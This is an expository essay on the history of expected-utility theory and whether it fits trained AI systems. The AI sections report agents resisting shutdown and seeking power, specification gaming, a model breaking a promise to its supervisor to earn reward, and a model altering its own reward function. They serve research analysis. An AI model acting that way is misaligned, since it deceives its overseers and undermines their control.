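# Expected-utility maximization: from an idealized human chooser to a model of AI systems

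## The utility-maximizing agent and its place in arguments about AI

Expected-utility maximization is a rule for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. The chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the largest total. Economists and philosophers developed the rule into a theory of rational choice with an idealized person in mind. Researchers concerned about advanced artificial intelligence later applied the theory to AI systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), an early example by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, predicts that self-improving AI systems will come to represent their goals as "economic utility functions" and try to approximate rational economic behavior.

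Arguments that AI could be dangerous now rely heavily on expected-utility theory. In brief, the argument is that a capable enough AI will act as if it were maximizing expected utility, and most of the utility functions it could have are better served if it controls more resources and keeps running. So the AI will try to get resources and avoid being turned off, almost whatever its final goal, and this could bring it into conflict with the people who control the resources and can turn it off. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make a large number of paperclips. It has no hostility toward people, but it can make more paperclips with more metal, and it can't make any after someone turns it off.

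Philosophers have examined the later steps closely. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that are often conflated in the argument: that power would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will pursue it. For example, Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a similar gap for self-preservation. Staying on is useful for many goals, but the conclusion that shutting down an AI would be catastrophically difficult requires further, stronger premises.

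The bank case casts doubt on a guess about what AI systems will value, but it is no objection to expected utility, because someone who puts a large negative utility on robbing people maximizes expected utility by leaving banks alone. The first step of the argument raises the separate question at issue here, which is why we should expect an AI to behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Thorstad sets this question aside, but observes that many arguments that agents will pursue power because it is useful rest on an assumption of something like expected-utility maximization, and that this assumption "may not be obvious".

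### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A preference relation ranks options in pairs. "The agent prefers A to B" can mean that the agent would choose A over B, a common reading in economics, or that the agent judges A to be better. Most philosophers of decision theory favor the second reading because they want the theory to explain choices by what goes on in the chooser's mind. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even philosophers with that aim should adopt the first reading. The difference matters in practice for AI systems, because it is easy to record which option a language model picks but much harder to establish that the model judges one option to be better than another.

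A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. No ticket is necessary: leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery over getting wet and staying dry. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that reproduces the agent's preferences. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is the probability-weighted sum of the utilities:

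EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks, from the lotteries open to it, one with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. Mathematicians have proved that a utility function exists for any agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms, so the agent need not start out with one.

Two agents are each offered a lottery with a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which they can spend, and a 50% chance of nothing. The first agent's utility is the number of tokens it has, u(x) = x, so the lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. The second agent's utility is u(x) = √x, so each further token adds less utility than the one before. Its expected utility for the lottery is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24.

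The two results, 10 and 2.24, are on different scales, so the agents are better compared by their certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they find exactly as good as the lottery. The certainty equivalent is 10 tokens for the first agent and 5 for the second, because √5 is about 2.24. If each were offered 7 tokens for certain in place of the lottery, the first would decline and the second would accept.

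Neither agent has made a mistake under the theory. The lottery's expected value, the probability-weighted sum of the tokens, is 10 for both agents. Both maximize expected utility, but only the first maximizes expected value. People often confuse the two, which matters when the chooser is an AI, because a system that refuses a bet with favorable odds in money or tokens may be consistent and just cautious. To show that it departs from the theory, one has to check whether its choices are consistent with each other.

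The distinction between money and utility is older than the modern theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on expected utility retells a 1738 example by Daniel Bernoulli, in which a rich man, but not a pauper, may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance of 20,000. Applying the square-root function to a person's whole wealth gives the same result. The ticket is worth 5,000 ducats to somebody who owns nothing else and about 9,975 to somebody who already has a million.

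Both token agents rank sure amounts identically, since each always wants more. They differ only in how they rank lotteries, so a utility function has to record more than the order of outcomes. The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered (utility 5), while leaving it means getting wet (0) or walking dry and free (10). The expected utility is 5 for taking it and 4 for leaving it. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any choice.

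### Acting as if, and actually calculating

On the as-if reading, "this agent maximizes expected utility" means only that an observer can describe the agent's choices that way, whatever happens inside it. On the mechanism reading, the agent contains probabilities and utilities and computes with them. Decision theorists divided along these lines long before anyone applied the theory to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, contrasts the view that utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, with the view that it is only a convenient way to represent preferences. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), philosophers typically hold the first, realist view and economists the second.

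A third agent shows how much the two readings can differ. It follows a rule of thumb, taking the sure offer if it is more than a quarter of the prize. When the alternative is an even chance of a prize or nothing, this agent makes the same choices as the square-root agent, whose certainty equivalent for an even chance of X tokens is (½√X)², or X/4. An observer who had seen only gambles of this kind could describe the third agent as an expected-utility maximizer and predict every choice correctly, even though the agent computes no square roots and ignores probabilities.

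If the chance of winning the 20 tokens falls to 10%, the square-root agent's certainty equivalent drops to 0.2 tokens, so it would take a guaranteed 1 token over the gamble. The agent with the rule of thumb would still accept only a guaranteed amount above 5 tokens.

More data would have shown that the fit was misleading in this case, but data about choices cannot settle every case. The philosopher Lyle Zynda observed that preferences that fit expected-utility maximization also fit the maximization of some other quantity, with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Elliott starts from this observation in *Realism and representations in decision theory* and asks when such alternatives are different psychological theories and when they are the same theory in other notation. Either way, we cannot tell from a good fit alone what produced the choices.

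Okasha thinks the realist reading is better for describing agents, but that theorists need the as-if reading to say how agents ought to choose. The argument about AI risk is a prediction, and its first step is only the claim that AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility. But the prediction is about systems more capable than any yet tested, in situations that have not yet come up. An as-if description based on past choices holds in such cases only if whatever produced the pattern continues to produce it. The argument therefore needs either some knowledge of the mechanism or an independent reason to expect the pattern to hold.

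### What a training algorithm leaves behind

The systems in question are mostly trained neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. The network takes in numbers that encode text or an image, multiplies and adds, and produces other numbers. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. A training algorithm sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training most relevant here, the network produces an output, a grader (often another program) gives that output a score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This process repeats a great many times.

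The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise its score. The resulting network doesn't have to contain the score, an estimate of it, or a search for the best option. A network that has learned effective responses can score as well as one that calculates which option is best.

Alex Turner, who writes under the name TurnTrout, made this case at length in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A utility function says how good outcomes are relative to each other, whereas reward, in Turner's account, strengthens whatever computation came before it. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, the training strengthens the routines that spot trash and grab it, but it need not make the robot want reward. Some object that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce something that pursues reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness,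 yet few people make fitness their aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that reliably comes with it. If the agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as it favors getting reward.

A toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect. A simulated policy earned reward based on each action's hidden quality. The actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

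Larger systems provide stranger cases, which bear on expected utility in different ways. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low and learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent did what the reward favored, so the fault was in the reward. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned something other than what was rewarded, though it could still be described as maximizing keys. Such cases reveal problems with the design more than with the theory. A network whose behavior as a whole fits no single utility function would be a harder problem for the first step of the risk argument. Writers sympathetic to the worry about power allow for this possibility. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* argues that many kinds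 of decision-makers tend to seek power, but grants that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

All this shows that training need not produce a maximizer of the score, but it still might, and recent evidence makes that somewhat more plausible. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) agree that a model can earn high reward without representing reward, but they looked for models that do represent it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and fine-tuned copies of each on synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that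 the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

Over this run, the model's behavior came to depend much more on its estimate of what the grader would reward. This is much narrower than having a utility function that governs all its choices. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another.

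Turner has also withdrawn an argument from the 2022 essay, that a network early in its training has no concept of reward for the training to strengthen. In a follow-up, Turner points out that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks it more likely than before that a network will pursue the reward signal for its own sake, but still expects that ordinary training will not cause this unprompted. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

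The variety of training tasks may strongly affect whether a model learns to seek reward. Each narrow habit earns reward only on its own tasks, while thinking about what will score well can earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare.

### Model, analogy or stipulation

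A writer can apply expected utility theory to a trained network as a model, an analogy, or a stipulation. It is a model if the writer offers it as a simplified description of real networks, in which case its predictions about their behavior can turn out false. It is an analogy if the writer uses a likeness between networks and the idealized human chooser to suggest what to look for, without claiming that the theory describes the networks. It is a stipulation if the writer supposes an agent that maximizes expected utility and works out what follows for anything that fits the supposition.

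In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) aims to state precisely the claim that power is useful for most goals. To do this, Tarsney assumes an agent that has some utility function and maximizes its expected value in every decision problem it could face. Tarsney is unusually open about this, calling it "undeniably a substantive assumption", though a standard one in AI safety research. The results hold for any such agent, but Tarsney does not try to show that trained networks are such agents. Tarsney is skeptical of the usual argument that they will be, which is that agents who violate expected-utility theory expose themselves to sure losses and that optimization will eliminate them.

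## 1926 to 1954: utility derived from a person's choices

The utility-maximizing agent that Tarsney assumes comes from work by Frank Ramsey, Paul Samuelson, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage between 1926 and 1954. All five wrote about people and derived utilities from choices or preferences, but they had different aims. Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something, and Samuelson wanted a theory of what consumers buy that data could refute. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numbers for the payoffs in games, and Savage wanted a foundation for statistics.

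Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote the essay *Truth and Probability* in 1926. John Maynard Keynes had argued that many probabilities have no numerical value, and Ramsey replied that we can measure a person's degree of belief by the gambles they would accept. Suppose someone's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 6 and 0. If they are indifferent between getting the 6 for sure and a gamble that yields the 10 if it rains and the 0 if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain is 0.6. To measure the utilities, Ramsey used a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake and considers as likely to be true as false, so that it serves as a fair coin. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the resulting representation theorem (a proof that preferences of a certain form fit the maximization of some utility function) "somewhat incomplete". Ramsey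 based the method on a rough psychology in which people do what they think will get them what they want. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced this psychological reading of probability with one on which probability is a condition of consistency for people who maximize expected utility.

### A test for shoppers

Economists, who were busy removing the psychology from utility, took little notice of Ramsey at the time. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, recounts how utility began in the 1870s as an amount of pleasure and became, in the 1930s, only a ranking of options as better or worse. Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, thought even the ranking was suspect, because it was still in the shopper's mind, where nobody could observe it. In the 1938 paper that started what became revealed preference theory, he complained that the most modern analysis still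 showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept".

In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) objected to how defenders of the old theory explained utility. They said that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximized their satisfaction. Removing the word "utility", which adds nothing, leaves only the claim that "people do what they do", which no purchase could contradict.

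Samuelson's way out was to ask which purchases a utility maximizer could never make. Someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. The weak axiom of revealed preference is that nobody who reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B ever reveals a preference for B over A. Suppose a shopper who buys only coffee and tea makes these two purchases:

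| | Cost of 4 coffee and 2 tea | Cost of 2 coffee and 4 tea | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: coffee costs 2, tea costs 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 coffee and 2 tea |
| Week 2: coffee costs 1, tea costs 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 coffee and 4 tea |

Each week, the shopper spent 10 on one bundle when the other cost 8. In week 1, the shopper bought 4 coffee and 2 tea, but could have bought 2 coffee and 4 tea with enough money left for one more coffee. If more coffee is always better, 3 coffee and 4 tea is better than 2 coffee and 4 tea. The shopper chose 4 coffee and 2 tea over both, so any utility function that fits week 1 assigns it a higher number than 2 coffee and 4 tea. By the same reasoning, any utility function that fits week 2 assigns the higher number to 2 coffee and 4 tea. So if more coffee and more tea are always better, no utility function fits both weeks.

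The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, which is enough when there are only two goods. With three goods, a shopper can pass every such comparison and still fit no utility function. Suppose a shopper buys one item on each of three trips:

- On the first trip an apple costs 2, a bun 1 and a cake 3, and the shopper buys the apple.
- On the second trip the bun costs 2, the cake 1 and the apple 3, and the shopper buys the bun.
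- On the third trip the cake costs 2, the apple 1 and the bun 3, and the shopper buys the cake.

The shopper has revealed a preference for the apple over the bun, the bun over the cake and the cake over the apple. No two of these preferences conflict, but the three together form a circle, so no utility function can give each item a higher number than the one it was preferred to. Samuelson suspected that ruling out circles of every length would be enough to guarantee a utility function. He couldn't prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and left it out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and economists call the requirement that there be no circles the strong axiom. Sydney Afriat later turned it into a practical test for any finite list of purchases.

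On the as-if reading, the utility function in these results describes purchases. Samuelson compared this to physics, where one can calculate how a ball rolls down a slope by treating it as if it minimized a certain quantity, without concluding that the ball deliberates. The description is useful if it yields predictions. For example, if a profit-maximizing firm buys more caviar when fertilizer becomes more expensive, it must buy more fertilizer when caviar becomes more expensive. An economist can predict this without having seen the price of caviar change.

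Samuelson did not think that every system can be usefully described as maximizing something. His counterexample was a model of the feedback between investment and national income, which he said "can in no useful sense be related to a maximum problem". He also complained that economists argued about whether companies maximize profits without asking what observable difference it would make. It is fair to ask the same question of anyone who claims that an AI system maximizes utility.

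Samuelson did not give up utility for good with his 1938 paper. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that he tried conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937, then settled from around the middle of 1938 on a utility that records only the order in which a person ranks options. That order is enough to explain what a person buys at known prices. If u fits a shopper's purchases, so does u³, or any other function that ranks the bundles the same way. Only choices between lotteries require more than an order, as in the example of the two token agents.

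### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, is about situations like poker, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. Often the best plan is to choose at random, for instance by bluffing on some fraction of bad hands. To compare such plans, a player has to average payoffs, and positions in a ranking can't be meaningfully averaged. The second edition (1947) contains a proof that payoffs that can be averaged this way exist for any player whose preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms.

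Write L ≽ M if the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M or finds them equally good, and L ~ M if the agent finds them equally good. Write pL + (1 − p)M for a lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. The theory treats such a two-stage lottery as the same thing as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, so the agent gets no thrill from an extra round. In the form now standard, there are four axioms:

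- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is a probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: for any L, M and N and any p greater than 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). A function v also represents the preferences in this way if and only if v = au + c for some numbers a > 0 and c, so u is unique up to scale and zero point.

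The proof is a recipe for building the utility function, and it is simplest when there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank them from a best outcome, b, to a worst, w. If b and w are equally good, every outcome gets the same utility and there is nothing more to do. Otherwise, set u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0. Any other outcome x lies somewhere between them, so by continuity there is some chance of b, with w as the alternative, that the agent finds exactly as good as x. It follows from independence that the agent always prefers a higher chance of b to a lower one, so only one probability will do. That probability is the utility of x:

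x ~ u(x)b + (1 − u(x))w

Now take any lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if we replace each outcome with the lottery between b and w that is exactly as good. After the replacements, only b and w are left as final outcomes, and the total chance of b is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

which is EU(L). So every lottery is exactly as good as some chance of the best outcome, that chance equals the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

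Suppose the square-root agent from the token example faces lotteries over 0, 5 and 20 tokens. It finds 5 tokens exactly as good as an even chance of 20 or none, so u(5) = 0.5. A lottery with an 80% chance of 5 tokens and a 20% chance of 20 then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the agent finds it exactly as good as a 60% chance of 20 tokens and a 40% chance of none. We can work this out from the agent's preferences without knowing that its utility function is a square root. The recipe gives √x divided by √20, the agent's original utility function in a different unit.

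The function u is unique except for its unit and zero. If the expected value of another function v represents the same preferences, then v(x) must equal the expected value of v for the lottery between b and w that is as good as x, so v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w). This rearranges to v(x) = [v(b) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w), which is u with a different unit and zero. Because each person's unit and zero are arbitrary, the theorem gives no way to say that one person's utility is greater than another's.

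Von Neumann and Morgenstern described utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", which is close to saying that they defined utility so that averaging it would work. They did not claim to have found a quantity inside the player.

The theorem lets people argue about expected utility one axiom at a time, and some axioms are harder to accept for real people than others. Many people can't rank a secure job near their family against an exciting one abroad, and wouldn't call them equally good either. This violates completeness, and von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that the axiom was realistic. Philosophers often defend transitivity with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with a sure loss. Someone who wouldn't accept even the tiniest added risk of death for any sum of money violates continuity.

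Independence was the most disputed axiom. It implies that if you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin toss for tea or soup to a coin toss for coffee or soup. An economist has reason to be suspicious of this, because nothing like it holds for bundles of goods. A shopper may prefer jam to pickles with toast, but pickles to jam with cheese. Samuelson was at first a severe critic of the theory. In *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, Moscati (2016) recounts how Samuelson wrote three papers against it within a few weeks in April and May 1950, and how letters between him, Savage and other economists changed his mind.

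By 1952 Samuelson was defending the independence axiom by arguing that a person receives only one of the prizes in a lottery, whereas they receive all the goods in a basket together. If a coin toss gives you soup, you won't also get tea or coffee, so the soup shouldn't affect which of those two you prefer. This is a good argument for someone who cares only about what they end up with, but it is less convincing for someone who also cares about the spread of risks they face. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published choices in which many people violate the axiom.

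### Savage's states, acts and consequences

The lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem have known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel, but most decisions don't come with known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had remarked in a footnote that one could derive probability and utility together from preferences, and Savage (1972) did so in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954.

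Savage was a statistician, and he meant the second half of *The Foundations of Statistics* to justify the standard methods of statisticians who define probability as long-run frequency. In a 1971 preface, he conceded that he had found no justification for one method after another. He saw no need for radical changes to the first half, on personal probability and utility, and that half became important in economics. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* describes the resulting economic agent as a Bayesian statistician who maximizes expected utility using their own probabilities and revises those probabilities consistently as evidence comes in.

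Savage introduced the framework with the example of a man making an omelet. The man has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If the sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
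| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Each column is a state of the world, which specifies everything that matters to the decision and isn't up to the man. Each cell is a consequence, which is anything that might happen to him. Each row is an act, or mathematically a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage assumed only that the person has a preference relation over acts, and did not assume any probabilities or utilities.

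The most important assumption about these preferences is the sure-thing principle. Savage explained it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy now even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of no other "extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that preferences form an ordering.

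Formally, if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event doesn't happen, the preference between them doesn't depend on those shared consequences. Suppose one ticket wins you a bicycle if it rains tomorrow, another wins you a guitar if it rains, and neither wins anything if it stays dry. If you prefer the bicycle ticket, you should still prefer it when both tickets also win a holiday if it stays dry. This principle is the counterpart of independence for events without stated probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg later challenged it with bets on urns whose contents are partly unknown.

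Savage used seven postulates. The first is that preferences over acts are complete and transitive, and the second is the sure-thing principle. The third requires that the person rank consequences the same way whichever state obtains. The fourth requires that the prize not affect which of two events the person would rather bet on. The fifth excludes people who are indifferent to everything. The sixth, a continuity condition, requires that one can always divide the world into events so improbable that changing what happens in any one of them would not reverse a strict preference. The seventh extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

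The postulates first give us the person's probabilities. Suppose the person can choose whether to receive a prize if A happens or if B happens. If they choose A, then A is by definition more probable for them than B. We can turn such comparisons into numbers with coin tosses. Four tosses have 16 possible sequences, and we suppose the person finds them equally good to bet on. If they would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any five of the sequences, but would rather bet on any six than on rain, their probability for rain lies between 5/16 and 6/16. More tosses narrow the range, and the sixth postulate lets us narrow it as far as we like.

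Once every event has a probability, every act is a lottery, and an argument like von Neumann and Morgenstern's supplies the utilities. For an act f with possible consequences c₁ to cₙ, the result is

EU(f) = P(f leads to c₁)u(c₁) + … + P(f leads to cₙ)u(cₙ)

and the person prefers whichever act has the higher total. The probabilities P are unique, and the utilities u are again unique up to scale and zero point.

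The claim that P is unique depends on the assumption that each consequence has the same utility in every state, which choices can't confirm. In a letter to Savage in 1971, the mathematician Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife must have a dangerous operation. Suppose, for example, that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, and that any sum of money would be worth five times as much to him if she lives. He will much prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on her death. Savage's method assumes that money is worth the same to him either way, so someone who applies it will conclude that he gives her a 5/6 chance. That conclusion is wrong, but it fits all his bets as well as the correct description does.

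### Small worlds and the axioms as norms

Nobody could apply Savage's theory to a whole life. A person would have to list every policy they might follow from now on, with its consequences in every possible state of the world, and choose the best policy once and for all. Savage called applying the theory this way ridiculous, and added that we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

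He answered that people should apply the theory to small worlds, simplified decision problems with only a few states and consequences. The omelet table, for example, ignores the possibility that the man will drop the bowl, or that the sixth egg is only slightly off. The consequences in a small world are not really final. Savage considered a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible. In the small world, owning the convertible is a consequence, but what it will be like to own it depends on the weather, repairs and much else. In a more detailed description, owning the convertible would be another act with uncertain results.

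Savage considered a small world satisfactory if the probabilities and utilities we get from it agree with those we would get from the full description. Since nobody can produce the full description, nobody can check this directly, and Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the problem at hand to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. He argues that the analogy is good for some problems, but that a different argument is more convincing for others. This seems right, since the omelet problem closely resembles a bet on whether an egg is good, while choosing a career doesn't much resemble any bet.

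These limits help explain why Savage offered the axioms mainly as norms. He allowed that they could be read as a rough psychological theory, but said he would mainly use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He had in mind the way people use logic. People who discover that their beliefs contradict each other usually take this as a reason to change a belief, and Savage thought that people who discover that their preferences violate an axiom would likewise want to change a preference. So a violation does not refute the axiom. A better objection would be that someone has understood the axiom, seen the conflict and still doesn't want to change.

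Savage had earlier defended expected utility as a hypothesis about behavior, in 1948 with Milton Friedman. They compared people to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that the player knows the geometry, though the player has never studied it. In Moscati's account, the correspondence that converted Samuelson also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting the theory. The normative emphasis lasted, and according to Zappia's *Rationality under uncertainty*, expected utility theory as economists have understood it since the late 1940s concentrates on what an ideal rational agent should do.

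The two defenses support different claims about any new kind of agent. The billiard-player analogy gives us reason to expect expected-utility behavior only from an agent that has become expert through practice, and only in the kinds of choices it has practiced. If we rely on the norm instead, we have reason to expect this behavior only from an agent that can notice conflicts among its own preferences and wants to resolve them.

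### What the theory removes from a person and what it presupposes

Savage's book assumes a person who has no trouble with calculation. The omelet table has two states and six different consequences, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible acts, and the man must have a preference between any two of them. He can perform only three, and the other 33 include one that leads to a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten. With ten states and ten consequences, he would have to rank ten billion acts. The theory also assumes that thinking is free and instantaneous. Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

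The theory also assumes that a person's tastes don't change. A shopper who stopped liking coffee between week 1 and week 2 could sensibly make both purchases in the coffee-and-tea example. The theory further assumes that the wording of a choice makes no difference. An operation that 90 of 100 patients survive and an operation that kills 10 of 100 are the same lottery, so under the theory, a person who accepts one and refuses the other has made a mistake.

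These simplifications idealize a single chooser, and the theory assumes that one exists. Suppose that the coffee and tea are for a couple who take turns doing the shopping. One always spends 80% of the money on coffee and 20% on tea, and the other does the reverse. With 10 to spend each week, they buy the bundles in the example. Each maximizes a utility function (x⁴y for one and xy⁴ for the other, where x is the amount of coffee and y the amount of tea), but the household's combined choices violate the weak axiom. The test can't distinguish one inconsistent shopper from two consistent ones. We can usually find out which it is with people, because each person has one body and one continuous memory. But when an AI system runs as many copies at once, someone has to decide what counts as the chooser before the axioms apply.

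The economist also has to define the options before seeing the purchases. If coffee in week 1 and coffee in week 2 count as different goods, the shopper never faced the same pair of bundles twice, so the two purchases don't contradict each other. It would be unreasonable to describe ordinary groceries this way, but the axioms don't forbid it. An economist who can redefine the goods after seeing the purchases can make any shopper's choices consistent, and the theory then rules out no behavior.

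Finally, a person's preferences must stay the same while an experimenter measures them. In the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each intermediate outcome gets its utility from a separate comparison with a lottery between the best outcome, b, and the worst, w. With 50 outcomes there are 48 such comparisons, and an experimenter needs several questions to settle each one. If the person's preferences change during the process, the experimenter can still write down 50 numbers, but they may not match the preferences the person had at any one time.

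## 1952 to 1992: how the theory fared when people were tested

In May 1952, before *The Foundations of Statistics* came out, Savage presented his axioms at a symposium in Paris. During a lunch break, Maurice Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two hypothetical pairs, and Savage's choices violated his own sure-thing principle. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he dealt with this conflict.

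### The Allais choices

In the usual round numbers, the two choices are:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people pick A in the first choice and B in the second. Neither answer is a mistake on its own. Option B in the first choice has an expected value of $1.39 million, but a cautious person can turn it down and still maximize expected utility. The trouble comes from combining the two answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Picking A in the first choice means that

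u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Picking B in the second choice means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1),

which is the opposite. No utility function fits both answers, however cautious it is. If we set u(0) = 0, the first answer requires $5 million to have less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and the second requires it to have more than 1.1 times as much.

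Allais attributed the pattern to a preference for security when certainty is within reach, and he didn't think it was a mistake. In a passage quoted in *A Million for Sure*, he wrote that people accept the independence axiom because they don't see all its implications, some of which "may turn out to be quite irrational in certain psychological situations". So he was attacking the theory as a standard for rational choice as well as a description of how people choose.

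Savage's prizes were half as large, and he gave the usual answers. He later redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, which looks like this in the round numbers:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
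| Second choice, B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage's pick makes no difference in either choice. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, the two choices are identical, since each offers the smaller prize for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of the larger one. Savage found that he would take the certain prize, so he kept his first answer and reversed his second. He wrote, "I have corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answer to the second choice.

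Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total of $2,228.41 seems hardly different. The man then realizes that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage doesn't explain in either case why the second way of looking at the problem is correct. The original wording invites people to compare a 90% chance of nothing with an 89% chance, while the ticket table invites them to compare a 1% chance with no chance.

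The axiom also didn't determine which answer Savage should change. Someone who preferred the 10 in 11 chance of the larger prize could have kept the second answer and given up the certain million in the first. So even an observer who was sure that Savage would restore consistency could not have predicted from the axioms how he would do it.

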